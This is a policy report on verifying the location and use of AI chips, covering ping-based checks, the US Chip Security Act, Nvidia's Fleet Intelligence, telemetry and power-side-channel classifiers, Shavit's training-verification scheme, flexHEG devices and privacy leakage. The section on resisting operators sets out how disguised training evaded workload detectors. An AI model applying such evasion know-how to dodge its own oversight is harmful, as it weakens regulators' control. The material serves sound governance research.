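The timing check locates whatever device holds the secret key. If a smuggler can extract the key from a chip, a cheap computer in Singapore can sign the random numbers while the chip runs in Shenzhen, and every check will succeed. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware, so that a stolen key would no longer be enough. Their prototype recognised previously measured chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy.

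These tests were small, and telling a few chips apart is much easier than telling millions apart. With an error rate of one in 10,000, a registry of a million chips would produce about 100 errors each time the operator checked them all. A fingerprint alone also can't show where a chip is. It has to be part of a ping, and the chip has to produce it quickly enough not to distort the timing measurement.

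Some chips don't respond at all, which is a more ordinary problem. A chip can't respond if it is broken, has no power, is still in its crate, or is in an air-gapped data centre (a site with no connection to outside networks). A smuggled chip won't respond either if its new owner blocks the connection, and the server's log looks the same in every case.

The operator can at least require owners to explain why a chip has not responded. Owners would declare in advance which chips are in storage, and an inspector could count and seal the crates. Every other chip would have to respond by a regular deadline, for instance once a month. Suppose that a registry covers a million chips, that smugglers have taken 10,000 of them, and that 2 per cent of the rest miss a monthly deadline for innocent reasons. The operator would have 29,800 unresponsive chips to ask about, about two thirds of which had not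 been smuggled. Because chips sit together in large clusters, this might require only a manageable number of enquiries. But the interval between checks also gives smugglers time, since a chip taken the day after it responds will not show up as missing for about a month.

The table compares the methods. Its cost figure for pings is IAPS's estimate for a software-only scheme and covers set-up and several years of operation.

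| Method | Cost | Precision | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site audit | High, as staff must visit every site | A room or rack | Chips that leave between visits |
| Owner certification | Low | The address the owner gives | False statements and chips left off the inventory |
| Tracker in a shipment | Low per shipment, but agents must choose the right ones | High while it stays with the goods | Chips after unpacking, and shipments nobody suspected |
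| Ping-based check | Under $1 million in total | About 20 miles at best | Silent chips, copied keys and remote users |
| Hardware fingerprint | Unclear, as only small tests exist | None without a ping | Silent chips and remote users |

### CSET's comparison of the methods

*Tracking AI Chips* (October 2026), by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, assesses five kinds of method: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, pings, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to. CSET asks whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and pings currently meet all four criteria. The other methods all fall short on security, and some also fall short on verifiability or accuracy.

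CSET then compared the costs of the two methods that passed. It simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

Pings are cheaper per check than inspections. If a software scheme costs $1 million and covers a million chips, it costs $1 per chip over several years. If an inspection cost $20,000 (an invented figure) and covered 2,000 chips, each visit would cost $10 per chip. Having a number of scenarios also helps because nobody knows how much smuggling goes on. Feldgoise says it matters a great deal whether 50 or 90 per cent of it goes undetected.

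Still, the simulation ranks two methods and doesn't show that either would stop much smuggling. Feldgoise expects pings to generate leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but he says that pings have serious limitations and that the size of their deterrent effect is unknowable. A failed ping only gives investigators a place to look, so CSET also wants physical inspections, particularly for follow-up. It recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, at first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria.

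### The US Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. It would oblige the Commerce Department to require security mechanisms on advanced AI chips that companies send abroad. A draft from July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), lists the mechanisms it would accept:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
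- periodic certification by a company with its headquarters in the United States, or its subsidiary, if it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips
- pings from a trusted landmark server
- any other method that the Secretary of Commerce finds can verify location with significant confidence

Only one of these is required, and the department decides which. The list is more lenient than CSET's, because certification depends largely on a company's own records.

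The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0. Rehman finds its deadlines much longer than those of the original bill. The last column of the table assumes that the act becomes law in December 2026.

| Step | Original deadline | Deadline in the March 2026 version | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism on exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
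| Require reports of suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Require the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory, within 2 years of the assessment | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

The department could move faster. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar's guide for policymakers, lists methods that the government could choose from and put in place in about a year.

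The duty to report also changed. Under the July 2025 draft, a licence holder had to tell BIS if it obtained "credible information" that a chip had moved, changed hands or suffered tampering. The March 2026 version requires a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. The company must therefore report a chip that stops responding even if it has no evidence of wrongdoing. BIS will also receive reports about many innocent owners whose equipment has broken down.

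Both versions allow but do not require the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and end user, which would amount to a registry. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory because it would help with current enforcement and could later support an international treaty.

The bill covers only chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A chip in a Texas data centre would need no mechanism, and a smuggler who bought it there would be unlikely to install one before taking it abroad. The July 2025 draft also does not require mechanisms on chips not marketed for AI data centres, so home graphics cards would be exempt.

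By December the bill was close to becoming law. Its supporters had attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. On 4 December 2026, Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, had agreed to include it. Her anonymous sources said that it had changed very little. The final text was not yet public and the defence bill had not passed, so the deadlines and duties above could still change.

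### The dispute over feasibility and kill switches

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the interview and adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

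Foster supports the bill, but other evidence backs his account. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop" and reports working prototypes on H100s. The trade associations' stronger point is that nobody has validated such a system worldwide. CAIS Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide the evidence. Both sides could be right, since pinging a few thousand chips whose owners cooperate is evidently possible, but nobody yet knows how many false alarms a worldwide system would produce.

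The associations also object that many data centres are air-gapped. The bill addresses this by accepting audits and certificates in place of pings, but air-gapped sites would then rely on either the more expensive method or the less secure one.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a location check can't distinguish a GPU in Singapore that serves an American company from one in a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. CSET accepts that a ping can't show who is using a chip. Since 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department has tried to address this by requiring licences for chips that go to data centres renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Enforcing that rule requires information about customers as well as chips.

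Critics have also worried that tracking would weaken the chips' security. In 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in its H20 chip. Nvidia's chief security officer responded with a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'*. A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely. Some opponents compare the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s device with a built-in way for the US government to read encrypted messages. The government abandoned it after a fierce backlash.

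The comparison is weak for pings. CAIS Action Fund points out that a ping needs only a software update under the owner's control and doesn't read the data on the chip or affect how it runs. But the group goes too far when it says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Under the bill, nothing in the act directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.) This clause means that the act can't be read as requiring kill switches, but it doesn't stop manufacturers from installing them or Congress from requiring them later.

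Foster told MIT Technology Review that he will introduce a stricter bill in the new year. Under it, an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate and would have to pass a licence check before it could connect. A regulator could then deny service to a smuggled chip, but whoever controls the licences would also have power over every lawful owner.

CAIS Action Fund also says that location data would stay with companies unless there is a problem to report, but it overlooks the department's power to keep a record of every exported chip and to demand the information needed for that record.

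### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional service for customers to monitor their GPUs. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the service could estimate a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. The customer installs a program that sends measurements to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia says the program can read data from a GPU but cannot change its settings or operation.

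On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Its chief executive testified to the Senate about chips reaching China three days later. Nvidia will also continue to check customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 0.5 per cent of the roughly 20 million AI chips in the world.

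The requirement's effect depends on details that Nvidia has not announced. According to Voltgrid News, these include the start date, the chip models and the consequences for an operator that refuses. TecnoAndroid adds that the company has not explained exactly how it will verify location during an audit. If the tool uses timed replies that chips sign with their own keys, it could meet CSET's criteria. If it mainly collects what customers enter about their own sites, it is closer to the inventory software that CSET rejected as insecure.

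Some customers will accept the burden if it makes chips easier to buy. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the tool if it helped to win approval for sales. He complained that the new licensing rules put customers who had already passed background checks through another layer of compliance and risked "vilifying an entire region".

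Fleet Intelligence collects far more data than a location check needs. According to CafeF, the tool sends Nvidia data including power consumption, temperature, hardware status and system configuration. Power readings can reveal when a company is training a model, so a neocloud that installs the tool to prove its chips' location also gives Nvidia evidence of how it is using them.

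## Finding out what the chips are used for

A location check might confirm that 32,000 chips are in a declared data centre in Texas, but it can't show whether they are training a forbidden model. A regulator can investigate their use in four main ways. From least to most intrusive, it can measure the electricity the chips draw, read their operating statistics, have them sign a statement about their software, or re-run parts of the work their owner has declared.

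The less intrusive methods give less detailed information. Power readings and operating statistics can suggest that a chip is training a model, but they don't reveal what data the model is learning from or what it will be able to do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job into checking that declared work is what the owner claims and checking that no undeclared work is going on. Attestation and re-running suit declared work, while power readings and operating statistics are more useful for spotting undeclared work.

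### Measuring the power supply

The simplest thing to measure is a data centre's total electricity use. At the rate given earlier (25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s), 32,000 chips draw about 40 megawatts. A site that drew far less over the past 90 days is unlikely to have completed a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP on such chips. An inspector can also compare the total with the owner's declarations. If the site used enough electricity for 10²⁶ FLOP but the declared jobs add up to 6 × 10²⁵, the owner has to explain the other 4 × 10²⁵, which is four times the EU's threshold.

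This comparison is rough, because the same amount of electricity can support more or less calculation depending on how well the software uses the chips. Baker and colleagues list predicting a job's power draw among the unsolved problems. Readings from a building's meter also can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms.

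A probe on the power cable of a single chip can pick up much more, because training repeats a cycle of three steps. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions for a batch of examples. In the backward pass, which takes about twice as much calculation, the chip works out how to change each weight to improve those predictions. It then makes the changes in an optimizer update, when its power draw dips briefly because it is mostly waiting for data from memory. Inference needs only the forward pass.

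In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times per second for five seconds at a time. They made 930 ordinary recordings of 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, and of 25 other jobs such as sorting numbers. They trained a classifier to label each recording as training, inference or something else. It was 97 per cent accurate on models absent from its training data, whereas guessing "training" every time would have been 55 per cent accurate. Accuracy was still about 95 per cent when they kept only one measurement in 256, so a much slower probe might be enough.

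All the recordings came from one chip, and the authors say they have yet to show that the method works on others. The inference recordings covered only the processing of a prompt, but a chatbot spends much of its time generating the answer.

### Reading the chip's operating statistics

Recent Nvidia GPUs already record statistics on how heavily they are being used. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of these statistics once a second. They cover how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the rates at which data enter and leave the chip. Reading them doesn't measurably slow the chip. The statistics contain no weights, code or training data, but they can still reveal something about the chip's users.

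The two researchers collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre GPU. Of these, 867 were training (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as rendering video or mining cryptocurrency. Their classifier used 30 seconds of readings to detect whether a chip was training, with 98.2 per cent accuracy. When they left one GPU model out of the classifier's training data and tested it on that model, accuracy was above 99 per cent.

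Simpler rules would not have worked as well. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 settings for jobs other than training and measured the arithmetic done under each for every byte moved to or from memory. About 35 per cent fell within the range typical of training, so the classifier has to use changes in the readings over time.

The classifier wrongly labelled about 3 per cent of recordings of other jobs as training. At that rate, a company that had 100,000 chips and trained nothing would have about 3,000 chips under suspicion at any moment. A regulator could demand stronger evidence before acting, but it would then miss more real training. It could also look for groups of suspicious chips, since a frontier training run uses thousands of chips together for weeks.

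No run used more than eight GPUs or trained a model with more than 70 billion weights. The tests also left out Google's processors and the mix of requests that a commercial service handles from many users. Rahman works at MIRI, whose draft treaty depends on this kind of detection. But the code for the test jobs is public, so sceptics can try to defeat the classifier.

### When the operator resists

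These accuracy figures are a poor guide to how well the classifier would work against an operator trying to hide what its chips were doing. The 98.2 per cent figure includes disguised runs, but the classifier had already been trained on other examples of the same disguises, and a determined operator would try a new one.

To test this, Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier on them, ending up with 20 families of disguises. These generally changed how hard the chip appeared to work, imitated other jobs or mixed training with inference. The researchers then trained the classifier on 19 families at a time and tested it on the remaining one. On average, it detected 92.2 per cent of the disguises it hadn't seen.

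In the last round, the simulated evader could study the classifier's inner workings. Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer stealing the regulator's detector. Some of the evader's disguises escaped detection up to 94 per cent of the time. After retraining on related disguises, the classifier caught one type of disguise 87 per cent of the time and the other only 43 per cent.

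Gargiulo and Kulp made 680 recordings of four disguises. They trained a classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the one left out. It caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the other, which mixed small, occasional updates with a lot of ordinary inference, 48 to 88 per cent of the time. An extra rule raised this to at least 98 per cent, but they designed the rule for this disguise, so it may not help against new ones.

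| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| What they measured | Nine operating statistics | Current in the power cable |
| Hardware | Nine Nvidia GPU models, up to eight chips together | One Nvidia H200 |
| Laboratory accuracy | 98.2% | 97% |
| Detection of unfamiliar disguises | 92.2% on average over 20 families | At least 99% for three disguises out of four |
| Detection of the hardest disguise | 43% | 48–88% without the extra rule |
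| Main weakness against an owner | The owner can falsify the readings | Inspectors need access to the machine |

(Gargiulo and Kulp give Rahman and Tajdari's average against unfamiliar disguises as 98.2 per cent, but that is the accuracy over the whole collection.)

In both experiments, the disguise that was hardest to detect changed only a small fraction of the model's weights. This method suits adjusting an existing model better than building a new one from scratch, so it would be a bigger problem for a rule like MIRI's limit on further training of existing models than for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

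Disguising training also slows it down. For the same amount of text, training takes about three times as much calculation as inference, and an operator can spread that work out but can't avoid it. Gargiulo and Kulp's three disguises that trained the whole model slowed training by 28 to 56 per cent on the four models for which they report the slowdown. With a 56 per cent slowdown, a run that would have needed 32,000 chips for 90 days needs about 73,000 chips to finish in the same time. Larger runs may also be easier to spot, because chips that train together exchange data in recognisable patterns. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training spread over several GPUs, though nobody seems to have tested this on the thousands of chips in a frontier run.

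But the operating statistics have to be genuine. A customer who rents chips controls only its own software, so a cloud provider can read the statistics reliably and could use them to monitor its customers. An owner controls the entire machine and could send the regulator old readings recorded during harmless work. To prevent this, Rahman and Tajdari want hardware that protects the readings from alteration, signs them and verifies the monitoring software. An inspector's own probe doesn't rely on the owner's software, but someone has to install the probe and probably guard it.

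Checking a GPU's own power readings against an external meter would make cheating harder. Rahman and Tajdari compared the two on one desktop computer, with the meter at the wall socket. During ordinary AI and scientific jobs, the rest of the computer used 68 to 80 watts. Several ways of disguising a job raised that to between 180 and 230 watts, because they gave the main processor so much extra work.

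Even a perfect classifier would only distinguish training from other work. To tell whether a run was above the legal threshold, the regulator would also have to link all the chips involved and add up their computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also warns that training and inference may come to look more alike.

### Having the chip attest to its software

A chip can also use the key that proves its identity to sign a statement about what it is running. This kind of attestation relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash, and finding another file with the same hash is practically impossible. Attestation has three steps.

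1. When the chip starts, built-in code calculates the hash of the software it is loading.
2. The chip signs the hash with its secret key.
3. The regulator checks the signature and compares the hash with those of programs it has approved.

This is most useful with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator can't read or alter. A developer could run an approved program there and prove that a model had passed a certain safety test, or that a run had stayed below a threshold, without showing anyone the weights.

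A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what it does. The same training program can produce a harmless model or a forbidden one, depending on the data and the number of chips. Someone therefore has to examine the program in advance and make sure it measures what the rule covers.

The hardware is only partly ready. Nvidia's H100 can already sign reports about its built-in software, but a frontier run would need thousands of sealed chips working together. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) reported that the sealed mode did not yet work for jobs spread across several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support them.

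Cloud companies use this technology to protect customers' data from other customers and from the cloud provider, but a regulator would need it to protect against an owner who can take the chip apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points to Intel's SGX, an earlier sealed environment in which researchers repeatedly found vulnerabilities.

### Shavit's scheme for checking declared training

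*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a large language model, combines attestation with re-running declared work. To show that no forbidden run took place, the owner explains what its chips did instead, and inspectors check this account against traces on the chips.

1. Governments set up a directory of who owns each AI chip, starting at the factory.
2. At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses it and copies the part of the model's weights that is in its memory. The owner stores the copy, and the chip records its hash.
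3. For every run, the owner keeps a training transcript, which contains the data in the order the model saw them, the settings, and copies of the whole model at intervals.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random from the directory. They confirm each serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the recorded hashes. They can do this on site or have the chips brought to a neutral place.
5. For each hash, the owner identifies the run that produced it and gives the inspectors a hash of the transcript.
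6. The owner loads the actual transcript onto a small cluster of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster re-runs a few segments of the training and checks that the results match the saved copies.
7. If the transcript passes, the cluster tests whether the run obeyed the rule, for instance by adding up its compute or testing the finished model.

The weights serve as a fingerprint of the training run. Each chip holds millions or billions of them, and all depend on the entire run up to that moment, so a different run is extremely unlikely to produce the same numbers. Because the chip copies its weights at random times, an owner can't swap in harmless weights just before a copy is made. Re-running a few segments takes far less computation than repeating the whole run, but the results will match only approximately because small hardware variations make two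 runs drift apart.

The inspectors see only hashes and the test results, not the data or the weights. Under MIRI's draft treaty, developers would instead show inspectors all their code and training data. The hashing scheme still burdens small projects, because inspectors can't tell the size of a run from its hash, so owners must keep transcripts for small runs too.

### How many chips inspectors must check

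A large run leaves traces on many chips, so inspectors can check a random sample, as they would to find chips missing from an inventory. Suppose a run uses a fraction *f* of all the chips and inspectors check *n* at random. Each check misses the run with probability 1 − *f*, so the probability of finding it at least once is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a run that uses a fraction *f* of the chips, inspectors need roughly 3 ÷ *f* checks. If the run uses 1 per cent of the chips, that is about 300 checks. The table applies this formula to the 90-day runs worked out earlier.

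| Run | Chips in the run | All chips | Fraction used | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP, one company | 32,000 | 1.7 million (OpenAI's at the end of 2025) | 1.9% | 160 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, anywhere | 32,000 | 20 million | 0.16% | 1,900 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, anywhere | 3,200 | 20 million | 0.016% | 19,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, anywhere | 320 | 20 million | 0.0016% | 190,000 |

Dividing the threshold by ten multiplies the number of checks by ten, so enforcing MIRI's ban by random checks takes about a hundred times as much work as enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP.

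The formula assumes that the directory is complete. A chip that isn't in it can't be selected, however many checks the inspectors make. The owner must also be unable to predict or influence which chips are selected.

Finally, the formula assumes that a check on any chip involved in the run will reveal the run. Shavit allows for chips that haven't yet recorded a hash. If a chip records one every ten days on average, the chance that it has at least one after 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, or 95 per cent. This raises the number of checks in the first example from 300 to about 315. But if owners could explain away nine hashes out of ten with forged transcripts, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks.

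Shavit finds that using fewer chips for longer hardly helps an owner avoid detection, because a longer run goes through more rounds of inspection. He estimates that catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world, with 90 per cent probability and within 30 days of its end, would take about 232,000 chip checks a year. This assumes that the world has 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and that the run lasts a year and so needs only about 100 of them. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, the work would take 232 people, slightly fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. With today's 20 million chips, it would take twice as many.

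### The problems Shavit leaves open

The hardest problem is that an owner might be able to forge an innocent-looking transcript that leads to the same weights as the forbidden run. Researchers had already proposed a related test, in which people prove they own a model by showing how they trained it, and other researchers had found ways to fool it. Shavit's version is harder because the owner knows the real history and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the run. He defines what a secure test would have to achieve but doesn't have one.

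One promising defence is to make owners record a hash of the training data and their order before training begins, when nobody knows what weights will result. A follow-up, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), reports that this rules out forgeries that other researchers had demonstrated on small models. But Shavit sees no obvious way to apply it to reinforcement learning in which a model learns from its own attempts, because those data don't exist in advance. Developers rely much more on this kind of training now than they did in 2023, so the gap has become more serious.

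AI chips do other work besides training models, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was being used for training. Until someone found one, the scheme would have to let owners exempt some of their chips, and it could verify only the rest. The 2026 classifiers might make it possible to exempt fewer chips.

Shavit expects that a government with unlimited access to its own chips could defeat their protections. Most such attacks damage the chip, so inspectors would look for marks. They would not notice a hidden weakness built into every chip at the design stage. Shavit considers that problem too large for his paper, but suggests using security components whose designs anyone can examine.

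Chips without the necessary features limit the size of the runs that the scheme can detect, and companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of them by 2023. Several owners could also combine a few chips each, so an inspector who checked only one owner would find little. An international inspectorate could treat all the world's chips as belonging to one owner, but this increases the number of checks, as the table shows.

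The scheme isn't meant to control how people use a model once someone has trained and copied it. Shavit says doing that through hardware would mean policing people's personal computers, which he calls "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Many of these difficulties arise because the evidence comes from a machine that its owner controls. Petrie and colleagues propose to address this with a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), which would put each AI chip, or a small group of chips, in a sealed enclosure with a second processor. All data going to and from the AI chip would pass through this "guarantee processor", which could also observe some of what happens inside the chip.

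The guarantee processors could exchange signed messages and combine their records. For example, they could jointly certify that a model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, without disclosing the exact amount. If someone tried to open an enclosure, it would erase its secret keys and could no longer sign anything. Owners or governments could choose a stricter setting that also destroyed the AI chip. The designs would be public so that rival states could look for hidden weaknesses.

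FlexHEGs could also enforce rules. A guarantee processor could refuse to continue a run above a certain size without a licence, or stop the chip if nobody had updated its software for three months. Depending on the agreement, either the owner or a group of states could change the rules. A device with these settings would be the kind of kill switch that critics of the Chip Security Act fear. A flexHEG that only produced evidence would raise fewer objections, but owners would have to trust that nobody could later switch on enforcement.

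Nobody has built a full version. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes designs ranging from changes to existing software and firmware, to hardware added to existing chips, to features built into new ones. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to support simpler rules.

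Hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers at a 2024 workshop were similarly cautious. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports their conclusion that tamper resistance, the protection of trade secrets, cost and the variety of chip designs all need more research. The paper also discusses a narrower device that would encrypt the links between chips. It could show which chips were working together and, if the law required it, limit how many could do so.

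The guarantee processor might slow the chip down, because every piece of data passes through it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published estimate of the possible slowdown. It adds that concentrating security in one processor makes it easier to protect, but also lets one successful attack defeat the whole device.

### Which mechanisms are ready

The same paper, published in April 2026, sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness. The table simplifies the paper's ratings. Some mechanisms appear twice because one version is closer to ready than another.

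| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud providers' billing and usage records; workload classification where customers cooperate; rough power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; refusal of cloud service; export controls; reporting duties; controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Near term | Workload classification where operators resist; identity checks on cloud customers; location pings; chip registries; attestation with existing commercial hardware; limits on networks between chips; full control of chip production |
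| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant counters of a chip's operations; attestation of AI workloads; proof of training, including Shavit's scheme; flexHEG; hardware off-switches; remote disabling; licences that hardware enforces |
| Speculative | Training runs that can start only with several parties' cryptographic approval; network limits built into chips |

These ratings come from one researcher's review of published work. When they appeared, nobody had systematically tested workload classification against resistance. Rahman and Tajdari did so two months later, and their results seem consistent with the near-term rating.

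The mechanisms that are ready mostly help a government supervise companies that broadly cooperate, while most of those that rival states would need to verify a treaty require more research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work started at the beginning of 2027, such a system could come to cover most of the relevant computing sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035.

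How secure the hardware has to be depends on who is likely to attack it. Companies trying to avoid a licence fee would mostly look for flaws in the software, and existing protections can make that difficult. A criminal group might attack a few chips physically. A government could take a chip apart in a specialist laboratory, but would struggle to do this to thousands of them. The paper considers a weakness planted during manufacture the more serious threat from governments. It recommends hardware that shows evidence of tampering, since no hardware can resist every attack.

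Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on equipment: security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and physical sensors combined with the re-running of declared work. They expect that states could circumvent all three until researchers make substantial progress. The other three are whistleblower protection, staff interviews, and national intelligence. These need little new technology, but they depend on information from people, and intelligence agencies may spy on those people to get it.

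## What hardware monitoring reveals about people and how to limit it

An AI chip's serial number can identify a person only when somebody combines it with other records, most of which already exist. If someone asks a chatbot about a rash at 9.14 in the evening, a monitor on the chip that produces the answer registers only that the chip was busy. The table shows which records connect that reading to the person and the question.

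| Link | Record that makes it | Who usually holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| Chip to cluster | Inventory and network map | Data-centre operator |
| Cluster to operator | Chip registry | Manufacturer or regulator |
| Operator to customer account | Scheduling and billing records | Cloud provider |
| Customer account to user | Log-in records | Chatbot company |
| User to prompt | Conversation logs | Chatbot company |

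A regulator with only the chip registry can trace a chip no further than its operator. To identify the people using it, the regulator has to obtain the cloud provider's records and then the chatbot company's. People's privacy therefore depends partly on different organisations holding these records. Google designs AI chips, owns data centres and runs a chatbot, so a single demand to Google could obtain all of them.

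How much a chip's readings reveal about a person also depends on how many people share the chip. A chip that serves a popular chatbot handles many people's requests, and its readings mix them together. But if a self-employed programmer rents a chip for herself, the readings show when she works.

### What each kind of data gives away

The registry reveals more about location than a ping does, because the registry contains the declared address, while a ping is accurate to about 20 miles at best. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often chip locations identify individuals.

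Power readings and operating statistics mostly reveal the type of job. The classifiers described earlier only sorted jobs into broad types, so their results don't show how much more a determined analyst could extract. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) points out that attackers in other settings have used a device's power draw to recover its secret keys. Taking fewer readings is a precaution that would sacrifice little, since Rahman and Tajdari's classifier needed only one per second.

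The best evidence of leakage about individuals comes from network traffic. McDonald and Bar Or, of Microsoft, asked 28 commercial language models whether money laundering is legal. They used 100 versions of the question, 100 times each, mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions, and recorded the encrypted traffic. Encryption hid the words, but chatbots send an answer in pieces as the model produces it, and encryption lengthens each piece by a constant amount. Software trained on the lengths and timing of the encrypted pieces could pick out the conversations about money laundering.

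They scored the software on how well it found those conversations without raising false alarms, with 100 per cent being perfect. It scored above 98 per cent for 17 of the 28 models. Google's and Amazon's models leaked less, with scores between 71 and 84 per cent, perhaps because those companies send words in larger batches. Batching, random padding and dummy packets all reduced the leak, but none stopped it.

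McDonald and Bar Or also estimate how well an eavesdropper would do if there were 10,000 harmless conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they project that the eavesdropper would find 5 to 20 per cent of the money-laundering conversations with no false alarms. Their sample is too small to establish this. Even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions raised a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as one in 3,900 (the 95 per cent upper limit, about 3 ÷ 11,716). At that rate, the eavesdropper would flag about 2.6 of every 10,000 harmless conversations, or at least 13 for each money-laundering conversation it found. The method would then be less reliable, but hardly less worrying for the innocent people it flagged.

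Other researchers have found similar leaks. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) computes 176 statistics from the size, timing and order of encrypted packets, and uses the same recording to infer both the model and the category of prompt. *NetEcho* (2025) examines six kinds of trace in seven common set-ups to try to recover entire conversations. Some attackers need only response times. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of such attacks, reports that services can often generate predictable text faster, so these times give clues about the topic.

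A regulator doesn't need to see a data center's internet traffic to enforce a limit on training. Monitors on the links between chips can show which chips are working together. If the regulator monitored the building's internet connection instead, it could eavesdrop on users, as internet providers already can.

The data that the hardware processes reveals the most about people. It includes prompts, answers and training data, which may contain health records. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, states that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. A regulator who collected prompts would therefore be reading the private questions of a sizeable part of the world's population.

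### Personal, commercial and state secrets

The same data can threaten a person's privacy, a company's trade secrets or a state's military secrets.

| Data | What a person could lose | What a company could lose | What a state could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | A small owner's home address | Its expansion plans | The site of a military data centre |
| Power draw | A lone user's working hours | The date it started training a model | The level of activity at a military site |
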